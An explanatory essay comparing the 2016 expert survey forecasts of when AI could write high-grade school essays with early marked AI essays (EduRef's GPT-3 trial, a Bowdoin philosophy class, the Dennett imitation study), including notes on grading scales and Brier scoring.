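# AI-written philosophy essays at the level of good students, and the record of expert forecasts of AI ability

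## What counts as a good student's philosophy essay, and how a forecast is scored

Language models are programs trained on large amounts of text that write by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They can answer an undergraduate essay question in seconds or minutes, and since the early 2020s philosophers have marked such essays to see what grade they would get. Earlier, in a 2016 survey, AI researchers predicted when a machine would be able to write a school history essay that earns high marks. Comparing expert predictions with the marked essays requires knowing what markers look for and how to judge whether a prediction turned out well or badly.

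### What the essay has to do

A philosophy essay defends a claim with reasons. Jim Pryor writes in *Guidelines on Writing a Philosophy Paper* that it cannot merely report the student's opinions or those of a philosopher such as Descartes. He prefers a modest point that is well defended to an ambitious one that five or six pages cannot support.

Philosophy essay assignments tend to ask for an argument, an objection and a reply. *Reviving the Philosophical Dialogue with Large Language Models* (Smithson and Zweber, 2024) gives a typical example, in which students present the causal exclusion argument against dualism, then the strongest dualist response, then a physicalist reply. (Dualists hold that the mind is not physical. The argument against them is roughly that physical events already have sufficient physical causes, which leaves a non-physical mind nothing to cause.) Mayo-Wilson's *A Crash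 Course in Writing a Philosophy Paper* recommends a similar order, in which students present a philosopher's argument, analyse it, and then consider how the philosopher might answer and whether the answer convinces. University College Cork set a longer version in 2021–22, asking for 2,500 words on Alan Turing's "imitation game", the test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. Students had to explain what Turing thought the game was for, choose the most significant objection to it and find the best response.

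Stating someone else's view is harder than it sounds. Pryor warns that students waste a lot of time attacking positions that only resemble the one in the text. One of Pryor's examples is David Hume's view that ideas are the faint images, in our thinking, of vivid states such as seeing a red apple. A student who rearranges Hume's words without understanding them can write that ideas are faint images *of our thinking*, which is a different and odd claim. Pryor advises students to quote sparingly, explain the passage in their own words with an example, and admit where the text is unclear.

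Pryor describes a common kind of paper in which the student notices that a philosopher assumes A and derives B, dislikes B, and so rejects A. The student may well be right, but even a well-written paper of this kind gets a mediocre grade, because anyone could see from the start that rejecting A was an option. A better paper would give a reason to think A false, or show that B does not follow from it. The student should also answer the strongest objections, and each reply has to address the objection just raised. Smithson and Zweber tell their students to follow a single line of argument and leave out their other ideas.

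Markers grade the student's argument rather than the conclusion. Pryor says that markers may disagree about the right answer but will still have no trouble agreeing on how well a student argued for one. The claim that they will agree is empirical, and any test of AI essays that uses a single marker relies on it without checking it.

### What the marks mean

British universities generally mark essays out of 100 and group the marks into classes. A mark of 70 or more is a first, 60–69 an upper second (or "2:1"), 50–59 a lower second ("2:2") and 40–49 a third. American universities use letters, with pluses and minuses. There is no official conversion between the two systems, and universities that need one draw up their own. The University of Washington converts British marks into American grades, and the University of St Andrews' *Grade Conversion Table for Undergraduate Study Abroad* (2025)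 converts American grades into British marks for students returning from study in the United States.

| American grade | British mark, University of Washington | British class, University of St Andrews |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70–100 | First |
| A- | 65–69 | Upper second |
| B+ | 60–64 | Upper second |
| B | 50–59 | Upper second |
| B- | no entry | Lower second |
| C+ | 45–49 | Lower second |
| C | 40–44 | Third |
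| F | 0–39 | Fail |

Washington counts a B as a lower second and St Andrews counts it as an upper second, but both count a B+ as an upper second. A mark of 60, the bottom of the upper second, is therefore about a B+. A B- is a lower second, and since it would fall between Washington's B and C+, its mark is somewhere near 50. From here on, a "good student's essay" means one that would get an upper second or a first in Britain, or a B+ to an A in the United States.

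Departments also describe these grades in words. In Sacramento State's *Grading Standards for Philosophy Papers*, an A paper makes all the points essential to its thesis and explains the material correctly. A B paper makes most of those points but may treat one or two key elements badly, and a C paper may miss important and obvious points. Under Lancaster University's *Criteria for the Award of Marks on an Essay or Exam Answer*, a first must meet the upper-second standard and have at least some qualities from a list that includes exceptional lucidity, exceptional structure and an original approach. An essay can therefore get a first at Lancaster for exceptional clarity and structure without being original.

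Good results are also common in Britain. The most common is an upper second, which 48 per cent of students got in 2023–24, according to Times Higher Education's *Top marks fall by a fifth at some universities amid grade deflation*. In England, 28.8 per cent of full-time home graduates got a first and 77.2 per cent got a first or an upper second, according to the Office for Students' *Sector-level analysis of degree classifications over time* (2025). The regulator estimates that only 17.7 per cent would have got firsts if universities had still awarded degrees as they did in 2010–11, though it allows that some of the difference may be real improvement. These classes are for whole degrees, which average over many pieces of work, but they suggest that an AI essay with a mark of 62, an upper second, has done about as well as an ordinary British graduate.

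American grades have changed more. A's made up 20 per cent of Harvard's undergraduate grades in 2005, 40 per cent in 2015 and 60 per cent in 2025, according to CBS News' *Harvard faculty votes to limit number of A's awarded*. In philosophy courses, the share of students with an A rose from 30 per cent in 2015–16 to 66 per cent a decade later, according to the Harvard philosopher Susanna Rinard (2026), in *I Voted for the Cap on A's*. From the autumn of 2027, Harvard will limit A's to 20 per cent of a class plus four students. A's from 2016, 2026 and 2028 will therefore represent different levels of achievement, so a letter grade for an AI essay is most informative when the same markers have graded students on the same assignment.

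### Four claims that are easy to run together

Four claims about an AI-written essay each need their own evidence: that it earns a good mark, that a marker could not tell an AI wrote it, that it shows philosophical ability, and that it adds something new to philosophy. Someone who reads that the essay "got a 2:1" may conclude any of them.

The mark is the easiest to test. An experimenter gives the essay to an experienced marker, ideally with a rubric (a list of criteria with points attached), without revealing whether a student or a machine wrote it. This is called blind marking. It matters because a marker who knows that a machine wrote the essay may fail it for misconduct, even if it would otherwise earn an A. Sacramento State fails a plagiarised paper however good it is, and Smithson and Zweber treated AI-written papers in their courses as academic misconduct.

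Whether markers can detect a machine-written essay is a separate question from what mark it deserves. A marker might recognise a machine's essay by its even tone and still think it worth 65, or might easily mistake a weak one for the work of a first-year student. To measure detection, the experimenter has to ask markers to guess whether a human or a machine wrote each essay, then compare their guesses with chance.

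In their argument about philosophical ability, Smithson and Zweber imagine four students. One pastes the question into ChatGPT and hands in the result. Another copies the structure of a sample paper and swaps in new examples. A third writes down the first objection and the first reply that come to mind, both of which happen to be important. A fourth tries several structures, throws out unpersuasive objections, and settles on a good one after real thought. All four could in principle submit the same paper. Smithson and Zweber call this gap between a paper and the thinking behind it the "thought-process gulf", and they point out that it existed long before language models.

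When they write that a paper can look good with little philosophical effort, they mean only that it can impress undergraduates who have never taken a philosophy class. They set aside how good AI papers really are, and even assume for the sake of argument that language models write poor ones and always will. Models have improved a great deal since, but the argument doesn't depend on their writing badly. If anything, the gap between a paper's quality and the effort behind it is wider when the paper is good.

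A post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, *A Philosopher’s Reflections on Teaching in a World with AI*, defends long writing assignments, arguing that sentences a student has thought over and revised show comprehension better than an exam answer does. That seems right if students do think over and revise their sentences, as the post openly assumes. Another post there, *Conversation Starter*, notes that even without cheating, equal grades don't prove equal learning, since two students can earn the same A although one of them began with almost no background in philosophy.

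The effort missing from Smithson and Zweber's example is the student's, so the example doesn't show that a language model lacks philosophical ability, and they draw no conclusion about the program. The gulf they describe does make a single essay weak evidence about whatever produced it. Answers to follow-up questions would be better evidence. Smithson and Zweber borrow Plato's complaint that a written text cannot answer a reader's questions, whereas in a conversation one can find out what somebody *would* say to a new objection.

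The mark has even less to do with novelty. Pryor wants students to think independently but says that a paper need not break new ground, and Smithson and Zweber do not set essays on utilitarianism to discover new arguments about it. An undergraduate essay can earn a high mark even if specialists already know every idea in it. Establishing that an idea is new takes readers who know the research literature, and their work would be closer to a journal's peer review than to marking.

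### How a language model is prompted for an essay

A language model starts from a prompt, the text a person gives it. The program splits this text into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for each token that might come next, picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the essay is finished. Many newer models generate a long stretch of working before the answer. Everything in the prompt affects the probabilities, so a bare question will usually produce a different essay from a prompt that also contains the set readings, the word limit and the marking criteria. The randomness means that the same prompt also produces different essays on different runs, and the person running the model can keep the best. Suppose that 30 per cent of a model's essays would earn 60 or more, the mark needed for an upper second. The chance that at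 least one of five essays does so is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. Someone able to recognise the good essay could then report an upper second from a model that usually falls short of it.

Human editing also makes it less clear what the AI contributed. Smithson and Zweber describe students who paraphrase a model's output sentence by sentence, which takes some work but hardly any philosophy. But an editor who cuts a bad objection or corrects a misreading of Hume has done part of the philosophical work. A mark for an AI essay is therefore hard to interpret without the prompt, the number of outputs and a record of the changes. University College Cork asked for similar information in 2022–23, when it required students to use ChatGPT for an essay, include transcripts and justify their choice of prompts.

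### How a forecast is scored

A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen, for instance an 80 per cent chance that blind markers will give a first to an unedited AI philosophy essay by the end of a certain year. Surveys of AI researchers often ask instead when machines will manage a specific task, called a milestone. The usual summary is the median forecast, the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. If five people say 2021, 2024, 2026, 2035 and 2100, the median is 2026, while the average is 2041 because of one very late guess. The median does not show the spread of the answers, which here is 79 years. The forecasting site Metaculus also takes a median of its users' predictions, giving recent ones more weight.

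Resolution means deciding whether the forecast event has happened. This is fairly simple for an election, but an essay raises the earlier difficulties again. The forecast "a machine writes an essay that gets a first" does not specify whose marking counts, how many attempts the machine may have or whether a person may tidy up the text, so two fair-minded judges could disagree by years about when it came true.

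Once a question has resolved, the forecast can receive a score. The commonest method goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a paper from the US Weather Bureau. Write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract it from the stated probability, and square the difference. The Brier score is the average of these squares over all of a forecaster's questions:

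Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. If the essay in the 80 per cent forecast gets its first, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it does not, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. A forecaster who answers 50 per cent to every question always scores 0.25, which *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* uses as the baseline that a useful forecaster should beat. The score on one question is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because events that are correctly given an 80 per cent chance still fail to happen one time in five.

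The Brier score squares the error so that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper". Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* considers a simpler rule that lacks it, in which the score is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, and higher is better. A forecast of 80 per cent then scores 0.8 if the event happens and 0.2 if it doesn't. Someone who believes 80 per cent can expect 0.68 by saying so and 0.80 by claiming certainty, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the same person can expect 0.16 by saying 80 per cent and 0.20 by claiming certainty.

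Median dates are hard to score this way. If one forecaster's median is 2026, that means a 50 per cent chance by 2026, which scores 0.25 whether or not a machine reaches the milestone by then. To separate good forecasters from bad ones, a scorer also needs the probabilities they gave for other years. For example, someone who gave the same milestone a 10 per cent chance by 2020 would take a penalty of 0.81 if a machine reached it in 2019.

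## AI researchers first predict when machines will write essays, 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports machine-learning researchers' predictions, made in May and June 2016, of when machines would be able to do various kinds of work, including writing school essays. The lead author, Katja Grace, worked at AI Impacts, a small research organisation in Berkeley that tries to forecast AI progress. Her team invited 1,634 people who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two of the leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied, just over one in five.

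People with strong opinions on a subject are more likely to answer a survey about it, so the team kept the survey to about 12 minutes and left its subject out of the invitation. They also compared the people who replied with a random sample of those who didn't. The respondents had fewer citations on average (2,740 against 4,528) and less time in the field (8.6 years against 11.1). Grace and colleagues call these differences small, though the citation gap seems large. Neither citations nor seniority predicted how soon a respondent expected very advanced AI, so the imbalance probably had little effect on the forecast dates. A more serious limitation for the essay forecast is that the respondents were machine learning experts who weren't chosen for knowing how teachers mark essays.

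### The essay question

AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, describes the task as writing a high-school history essay that "would receive high grades" and get past plagiarism detectors. The sample question was "How did the whaling industry affect the industrial revolution?"

A pupil can do well on a question like this by knowing some facts, such as that whale oil lit lamps and lubricated machines, and arranging them into a sensible account of causes and effects. The answer usually doesn't need the objections and replies expected in a philosophy essay. The 2016 task was therefore easier, and a machine that could do it might still have been some way from writing a philosophy essay worth an upper second.

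The condition about plagiarism was presumably there to exclude a program that finds an old essay and hands it in. A language model writes new sentences, so software that looks for copied text usually won't flag its essays. The wording doesn't make clear whether an essay would also have to get past software meant to detect AI writing, or what grade counts as high.

Respondents predicted when the task would be "feasible", meaning that a leading, well-funded lab could get a machine to do it in under a year if it chose to. This makes the forecast easier to confirm than to refute, because a highly graded history essay by a machine would show that the task was feasible by then, and perhaps a year earlier, while the lack of one may only mean that no well-funded lab has tried.

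The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim than the survey question supports. It lists writing high-school essays among the activities in which AI will "outperform humans", with the date 2026, but respondents had considered only an essay that would get high grades, which many pupils can write. It also lists translation, although respondents had considered translating about as well as a fluent amateur.

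### Two ways of asking for a date

Each respondent saw four tasks, drawn at random from a list of 32, so only 42 of the 352 considered the essay. Grace and colleagues put the timing question to them in one of two ways. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents gave the number of years until the task would have a 10, a 50 and a 90 per cent chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years framing, they gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. (The paper's appendix has 25 years as the middle horizon, but the questionnaire has 20.)

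Someone with a consistent set of beliefs should give compatible answers either way. Those beliefs amount to a curve that shows the probability rising over time, and the two framings only pick different points on it. The median answers for the essay, from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), were nevertheless far apart:

| Framing | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
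|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 10 per cent chance in 2 years | 50 per cent in 7 years | 90 per cent in 15 years |
| Fixed years | 25 per cent chance within 10 years | 50 per cent within 20 years | 90 per cent within 50 years |

The typical date for an even chance was 2023 under fixed probabilities and 2036 under fixed years. If the 42 people split evenly, each group had about 21 members, so luck may account for part of the difference. It can't account for all of it, because the fixed-years framing also produced later dates for most of the other tasks and for high-level machine intelligence, the survey's term for unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. People asked how long it would take to reach an even chance of high-level machine intelligence gave a median of 40 years, while those asked for the chance within 40 years gave a median of 30 per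 cent. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, found the same effect in a 2019 survey of a similar group, where the fixed-probabilities framing shortened the predicted time to human-level AI by 57 per cent.

Grace and colleagues knew of no good evidence that either framing gives more accurate forecasts, so they gave the two equal weight.

### From three answers to a curve

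To average forecasts across the framings, the team needed a probability for every year from every respondent. Three answers give only three points. They therefore fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, using a family called the gamma distribution, which statisticians often use for waiting times. A gamma curve starts at zero and climbs towards 100 per cent. Two numbers fix it: the shape, which governs how slowly the climb begins, and the scale, which stretches the whole curve along the time axis. When the shape is 2, the probability that the event has happened by year *t* is

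F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/θ) × e^(−t/θ)

where θ is the scale in years. This is the waiting time for two random steps that come one after the other and take θ years each on average. Nobody claimed that AI progress works like that. The curve is a convenient way of filling in the years between a person's answers.

The median fixed-probabilities answers for the essay (2, 7 and 15 years) illustrate the fit. With a shape of 2 and a scale of 4.2 years, t/θ is 1.67 at 7 years, so F is 1 − 2.67 × 0.189, or about 50 per cent. The same formula gives 8 per cent at 2 years and 87 per cent at 15, close to the 10 and 90 per cent that respondents were asked about. For real respondents, a computer searched for the shape and scale that minimized the sum of the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and the curve, a method known as least squares.

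A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so in general it cannot pass through all three of a respondent's answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined the method on answers from a later round of the survey and found that some of the fits were very bad. The curve tended to match two answers and miss the 10 or the 90 per cent point. In one case a respondent had given a 90 per cent chance by a certain year and the fitted curve gave 99.98 per cent, which reduced the remaining doubt from one in ten to one in five thousand. The respondents never saw the curves, so they could not correct them.

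Adamczewski also complains that nobody had justified the choice of the gamma family. Yet replacing it with curves that pass exactly through all three points hardly changed the averages. Most of the original fits were acceptable, and the bad ones made little difference in an average of hundreds of curves. The essay question had only 42 respondents in 2016, so one odd fit would affect its average more, but the fitting is still unlikely to explain a gap of several years.

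### Why the abstract gives 2026 and not 2023

The gap comes mostly from the averaging. For each future year, Grace and colleagues averaged the probabilities from all the individual curves. The combined curve for the essay crosses 50 per cent at 9.6 years. Counting from 2016 gives 2025.6, which the abstract rounds to 2026.

The paper calls this crossing point a "median", which readers could mistake for the middle one of the respondents' answers. Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, explains that the word refers to the 50 per cent point of the averaged distribution. The 7-year figure is an ordinary median, but only of answers from respondents given the fixed-probabilities framing.

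A rough calculation shows how the fixed-years group moves the date later. A gamma curve with shape 1.5 and scale 17 years gives 24, 50 and 88 per cent at 10, 20 and 50 years, close to that group's median answers. For 2023, this curve gives about a 16 per cent chance that a machine could write the essay, while the fixed-probabilities group's curve gives 50. The average of the two is 33 per cent in 2023 and reaches 50 per cent after about 11 years, in 2027. The published figure is a little earlier because the real calculation averaged every person's curve, not two typical ones.

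Both 2023 and 2026 are fair summaries of the same survey, and 2036 is a fair summary of the respondents who had the fixed-years framing. The abstract's date depends on giving the framings equal weight, which is reasonable when nobody knows which is better. But a reader who checks the prediction against events can choose from dates that span 13 years, and analysts who later scored these forecasts had to decide which version to use.

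### What the respondents thought easy and hard

The dates for other tasks show where the respondents placed essay writing among them. The first two columns of figures below are median answers from AI Impacts, and the last is the 50 per cent point of the combined curve from Grace and colleagues.

| Task | Years to an even chance (fixed probabilities) | Chance within 10 years, per cent (fixed years) | Years to an even chance (combined) |
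|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 4 | 90 | 3 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 5.5 | 55 | 5.6 |
| Translate about as well as a fluent amateur | 7 | 50 | 8 |
| Write the school history essay | 7 | 25 | 9.6 |
| Answer factual questions that have no definite answer | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 10 | 27.5 | 11.4 |
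| Write a New York Times bestseller | 30 | 1 | 33 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 35 | 5 | 33.8 |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 50 | 5 | 43.4 |

Respondents expected machines to write the essay slightly later than they could translate and slightly earlier than they could write a hit song. The forecast was close to the one for giving good answers to questions such as what causes the demographic transition (the historical fall in death rates and then birth rates). This makes sense because the question about whaling is similar but needs a longer answer. Respondents expected machines to fold laundry about four years before writing the essay.

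The forecasts then jump more than twenty years to the bestseller, the Putnam competition (an undergraduate contest whose problems are hard even for very talented young mathematicians) and original mathematics. In the fixed-years group, the median chance of a machine-written bestseller within ten years was 1 per cent. A reader who commented on Grace's post was puzzled by the gap, and suggested that a machine able to write a school essay would surely be most of the way to a bestseller.

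The tasks in the 2016 survey differed in the standard they set as well as in the kind of work, so the forecasts do not quite show that AI researchers thought mathematics harder for machines than prose. The translation task required the level of an unskilled amateur and the essay that of a good school pupil, while the Putnam task required the level of the very best entrants. The theorem task demanded even more, since the machine would have to choose what to prove and do so "routinely and autonomously". The bestseller task also set a high standard, because the book would have to outsell nearly everything else published that week. If the survey had included a school mathematics test and a prize-winning history book, the order might have been reversed.

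These long-range dates also came from few respondents, 27 for the bestseller and 31 for the theorems. The method of combining their curves affects the dates too. Zhang and colleagues take the median of the respondents' shape numbers and the median of their scale numbers instead of averaging probabilities, and they give 2059 as the 2016 date for a bestseller, where the original paper has 2049. In their own survey, three years later, the date was 2034, 25 years earlier than their figure for 2016. They suggest that the change may reflect progress with transformers, the design behind modern language models, which researchers introduced in 2017, after the first survey.

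### All tasks and all occupations

The survey's best-known results concern AI in general and give some idea of how firmly respondents held their views. Most respondents considered "high-level machine intelligence", in which machines do every task better and more cheaply than people. A smaller group considered "full automation of labor", when machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply. Both groups were to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

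An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The researchers should therefore have predicted the automation of all occupations no later than that of all tasks, but they predicted it much later. The combined forecasts in Grace and colleagues' survey gave machines a 50 per cent chance of doing all tasks within 45 years and all occupations within 122 years. The corresponding periods for a 10 per cent chance were 9 and 20 years.

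The gap also appears in the raw answers, so it doesn't come from the curve-fitting. Grace reports that in the fixed-probabilities framing, the median time to an even chance was 40 years for tasks and 90 for occupations. In the fixed-years framing, the median chance within 20 years was 10 per cent for tasks and 0.01 per cent for occupations. Respondents even put the automation of a single occupation, AI researcher, at 50 years, ten years later than machines that can do every task.

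The two groups answered under different conditions. Before giving a date for full automation, the occupations group had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may bring to mind difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not. Only the tasks group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which found the gap again in 2022 and 2023, mentions both possibilities. It adds that some people may have thought of occupations as including physical work, or may have answered about adoption despite the instructions. The researchers do not know which explanation is right.

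Any of these would mean that the answers depended heavily on what respondents happened to be thinking about. In a June 2017 post on Slate Star Codex Abridged, the blogger Scott Alexander, whose girlfriend was the survey's lead author, concluded that it is hard to say that AI experts have a strong opinion on the matter. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion here "undefined or unstable", though he still thinks it useful to combine the answers. Alexander's conclusion seems right for the date of very advanced AI, but the respondents could still have had useful views on other questions. They could have been unable to put a year on full automation and still have known that AI would master Angry Birds before the Putnam competition.

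Respondents also disagreed, and many did not realise it. Those who had studied as undergraduates in Asia gave a combined forecast of 30 years until high-level machine intelligence, and those who had done so in North America gave 74. Yet according to AI Impacts, more than half of those who considered the matter guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about the date.

The combined curve reaches a 10 per cent chance of AI better than humans after 9 years, but this average misrepresents the typical view because a minority expected very fast progress and pulled it up. In the fixed-years group, half of the respondents put the ten-year chance at 1 per cent or less, and in the fixed-probabilities group the median date for a 10 per cent chance was 15 years away. The claim in Alexander's post that half of the experts surveyed saw at least a 10 per cent chance within ten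 years is therefore wrong.

To test whether the forecasts were stable, Zhang and colleagues resurveyed the 2016 respondents in 2019 and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers. This group's date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence had moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the change was not statistically significant. A new, larger sample gave 2060, almost the same as the 2058 that Zhang and colleagues calculate for the whole 2016 survey, and they interpret this as stability. But the new sample had considered an easier standard, machines that do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker, which should have made the date earlier.

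It is uncertain how far this problem affects the essay forecast. Respondents considered the essay as one of four narrow tasks, without a series of occupations before it, and Grace says it is unclear whether people treated the narrow tasks more like the "all tasks" question or the "all occupations" one. She told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *How well can we actually predict the future?*, that her team had expected the two definitions of advanced AI to produce similar answers, and that asking researchers directly when it will arrive yields only "a small amount of evidence". The narrow-task forecasts had the advantage that they could soon be checked. The combined curves gave 20 of the 32 tasks, including the essay, at least an even chance of being achieved within ten years, and the 2017 paper presents these forecasts as a way to find out how reliable individual experts are.

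## First marked essays and professors' predictions, 2021 to 2023

Early in 2021, almost five years after the AI researchers made their forecasts, a language model got passing grades on college papers. The model was GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI had released in 2020. EduRef, a website about education, hired a panel of professors to write four assignments. GPT-3 and a few undergraduates and recent graduates wrote papers on them, and the professors marked the papers without names attached. TNW's *Who writes better essays* (2021) gives the grades:

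| Assignment | GPT-3 | Human writers |
|---|---|---|
| US history, on American exceptionalism | B- | B and C+ |
| Research methods, on how well COVID-19 vaccines work | C | B and D |
| Policy memo for a law class | B- | One of three did better than GPT-3 |
| Creative writing | Fail | From A to D+ |

GPT-3 never earned a B+, the lowest grade for a good student's essay, and none of the papers was in philosophy. The history paper is the closest of the four to the essay in the 2016 survey. Its B- is not a high grade, though a college professor presumably expects more than a school history teacher does. Some assignments had only two or three human papers, so the trial can't show how GPT-3 compared with students in general, and EduRef called it exploratory. EduRef reported that the professors' comments on the human and machine papers were similar, but that GPT-3's papers were shallower.

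GPT-3 also had help. Sam Larson, who managed the project, trimmed its papers for length and repetition but did not change their facts or grammar. For the history, research and law assignments, GPT-3 produced two papers each. Larson used whichever looked more like an essay, and the other usually just restated the question. For the creative assignment, Larson eventually had to start the story with "Once upon a time".

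The B- therefore went to the better of two attempts. *The Death of the Short-Form Physics Essay in the Coming AI Revolution*, a 2022 paper, points out that a student who wanted to cheat would also pick the best output. EduRef's grades are a reasonable guide to what such a student could have handed in, but they overstate how well GPT-3 wrote without that selection.

### A philosophy class grades GPT-3

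In the spring of 2022, Saul Cuevas-Landeros was taking a philosophy of mind class at Bowdoin College in Maine. Instead of writing the third paper, he offered his teacher, Professor Sehon, a machine-written one and warned him not to expect much. He described the result that May in The Bowdoin Orient, in *Sorry professor, artificial intelligence did my homework*.

The assignment was to explain, evaluate and argue against Sehon's own view that our everyday explanations of what people do are "irreducibly teleological", meaning that they appeal to goals and that no account without goals can replace them. For example, we might explain Juan's trip to the kitchen by saying that he went in order to get coffee.

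In *AI and The Future of Writing*, Cuevas-Landeros (2022) describes more fully how he steered the program. He used two websites that ran GPT-3 or something like it. On the first, he typed a sentence or two, deleted off-topic results and tried again until he had a decent opening, then kept pressing the button for more text. On the second, the program generated text that mentioned Kant and included an invented thought experiment about an emperor of China who refuses to let doctors cure his son's Down syndrome. He tried to return to the topic by typing a sentence with Sehon's name in it. The program repeated the assignment three or four times, and he decided the paper was finished.

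Sehon went through the paper with the class paragraph by paragraph and told them that a former student had written it. They liked the definition of teleology and the examples. They laughed at the emperor, and some pointed out that nobody can cure Down syndrome. When they reached the repetitive ending, Sehon suggested that the student had had trouble submitting the file. When he then asked them to grade the paper with their clickers, most gave it a B or a C. Cuevas-Landeros, who knew where it came from, gave it a D.

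These grades are probably too high. The graders were students, and Cuevas-Landeros wonders whether the result reflects their kindness more than the program's ability, since they would want the same kindness for their own papers. Sehon's excuse for the last paragraph must also have helped. Neither account includes a grade from Sehon. The assignment required an argument against his view, but neither account describes one, and a paper without one would be unlikely to get a B under standards like Sacramento State's. The vote is better evidence about whether readers could detect AI writing, because a class that had spent weeks on the topic read a very odd paper closely and apparently accepted that a student had written it.

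### Telling GPT-3 from Daniel Dennett

Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) tested detection more carefully in *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*. In March 2022 they fine-tuned GPT-3 on 15 books and 269 articles by Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher known for his books on consciousness and free will. Dennett supplied the texts. Fine-tuning is extra training that adjusts a model's probabilities so that its sentences more closely resemble the new material.

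The researchers asked Dennett ten questions, such as what a self is and whether we could build a robot that has beliefs, and he wrote answers of 40 to 122 words. They put the same questions to the model in a prompt laid out like an interview and collected four answers to each. They discarded answers that were much shorter than Dennett's, one that described his view in the third person and one that might have caused offence. They also shortened long answers, ending them at a complete sentence, and made the punctuation uniform. Unlike Larson and Cuevas-Landeros, they did not select answers for quality.

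Readers saw each question with all five answers and guessed which was Dennett's, so pure guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time.

| Readers | Number | Correct guesses, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Online participants with degrees, most of whom had taken no philosophy classes | 98 | 24 |
| Readers of Eric Schwitzgebel's philosophy blog | 302 | 48 |
| Experts on Dennett's work | 25 | 51 |

The online participants did not do significantly better than chance. The blog readers did about as well as the experts, which is less surprising given that more than half of them had graduate degrees in philosophy. The researchers had expected the experts to get at least 80 per cent. If the experts recognised some of Dennett's answers and guessed blindly at the rest, their score of 51 per cent would mean they recognised about 39 per cent of them. People rarely guess blindly, so the true figure may be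 lower.

The experts got 80 and 76 per cent on the two questions about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, and about 44 per cent on the other eight. Those two were easier because Dennett called the men "Dave" and "Jerry", while the model mostly used surnames.

The experts did worst on the question about robots. Dennett had replied that today's smart machines have no beliefs and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby. Only five of the 25 experts picked this answer, while 11 picked one from the model according to which some robots already have beliefs. In *Results* (2022), a post about the experiment on his blog The Splintered Mind, Schwitzgebel explains that some of Dennett's early work does seem to ascribe beliefs to machines. Dennett told him that he wished he had added a sentence saying so. Some of the experts' mistakes therefore came from the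 difference between Dennett's answer and his earlier work.

The model did not simply copy Dennett. The plagiarism checker Turnitin found no matches with the training texts, and a search for shared strings of six or more words found 21, mostly stock phrases such as "of course it begs the question". The forecasters of 2016 had asked for an essay that could pass plagiarism detectors, and by 2022 a model could evidently meet that requirement.

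Schwitzgebel and colleagues treat the difficulty of telling the answers apart as an indirect measure of quality, and conclude that the quality was often very high. That seems too generous if quality means what a marker looks for. The experts were judging which answer Dennett would give, so they would choose a vague answer that sounded right over a well-argued one that contradicted him. On free will, 11 of them chose an answer from the model. It called the question huge and complex, said there are different types of freedom, and gave one example. It would earn very few marks as an essay because it doesn't say which types are worth having.

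The model's answers were also only 37 to 146 words long, too short for an argument, an objection and a reply. The researchers acknowledge that the answers lacked "lengthy argumentative structure" and leave longer ones to future work. They say the experiment was not a Turing test, because nobody could ask follow-up questions, and they assume the experts would have caught the model in a proper one. The study shows that GPT-3 could imitate a philosopher's short remarks well enough to fool experts about half the time. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of language models in research, overstates this by saying that the study shows the models can "convincingly replicate philosophical reasoning".

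### Philosophers mark ChatGPT

Thomas Basbøll, a writing coach, responded to the Dennett results within days in *The Automatic C*. He had been getting GPT-3 to write student essays, including one on the causes of the Great Depression. He explains in *Will AI Disrupt the Essay?* that he added that essay's in-text references by hand. He wrote that GPT-3 was getting "mainly Cs, even under my tutelage", and that its philosophy consisted of brief answers to easy questions. He expected the reply "give it a few years".

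OpenAI released ChatGPT four months later, in November 2022. It needed much less careful prompting than GPT-3, and many teachers tried it on their own assignments. Amod Lele, a philosophy blogger and teacher, gave it an assignment like those he set his classes and thought the result deserved a B or B-. It disturbed him that a student could now get a passable paper with no effort, but he was reassured that a good paper still seemed to need a person to write it.

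Larry Shapiro, a philosopher at the University of Wisconsin, thought more highly of ChatGPT's work and worried less. He wrote in a Washington Post column, quoted at length in Leiter Reports' *One philosopher is not worried about ChatGBT*, that he planned to do "pretty much nothing" about chatbots. He argued that few of his students would ever need the philosophy of mind at work, but many would have to write a letter or an analysis, and they learn to do that by writing essays and reading his comments. He thought exams in class couldn't replace this, because no one expects polished prose in an hour.

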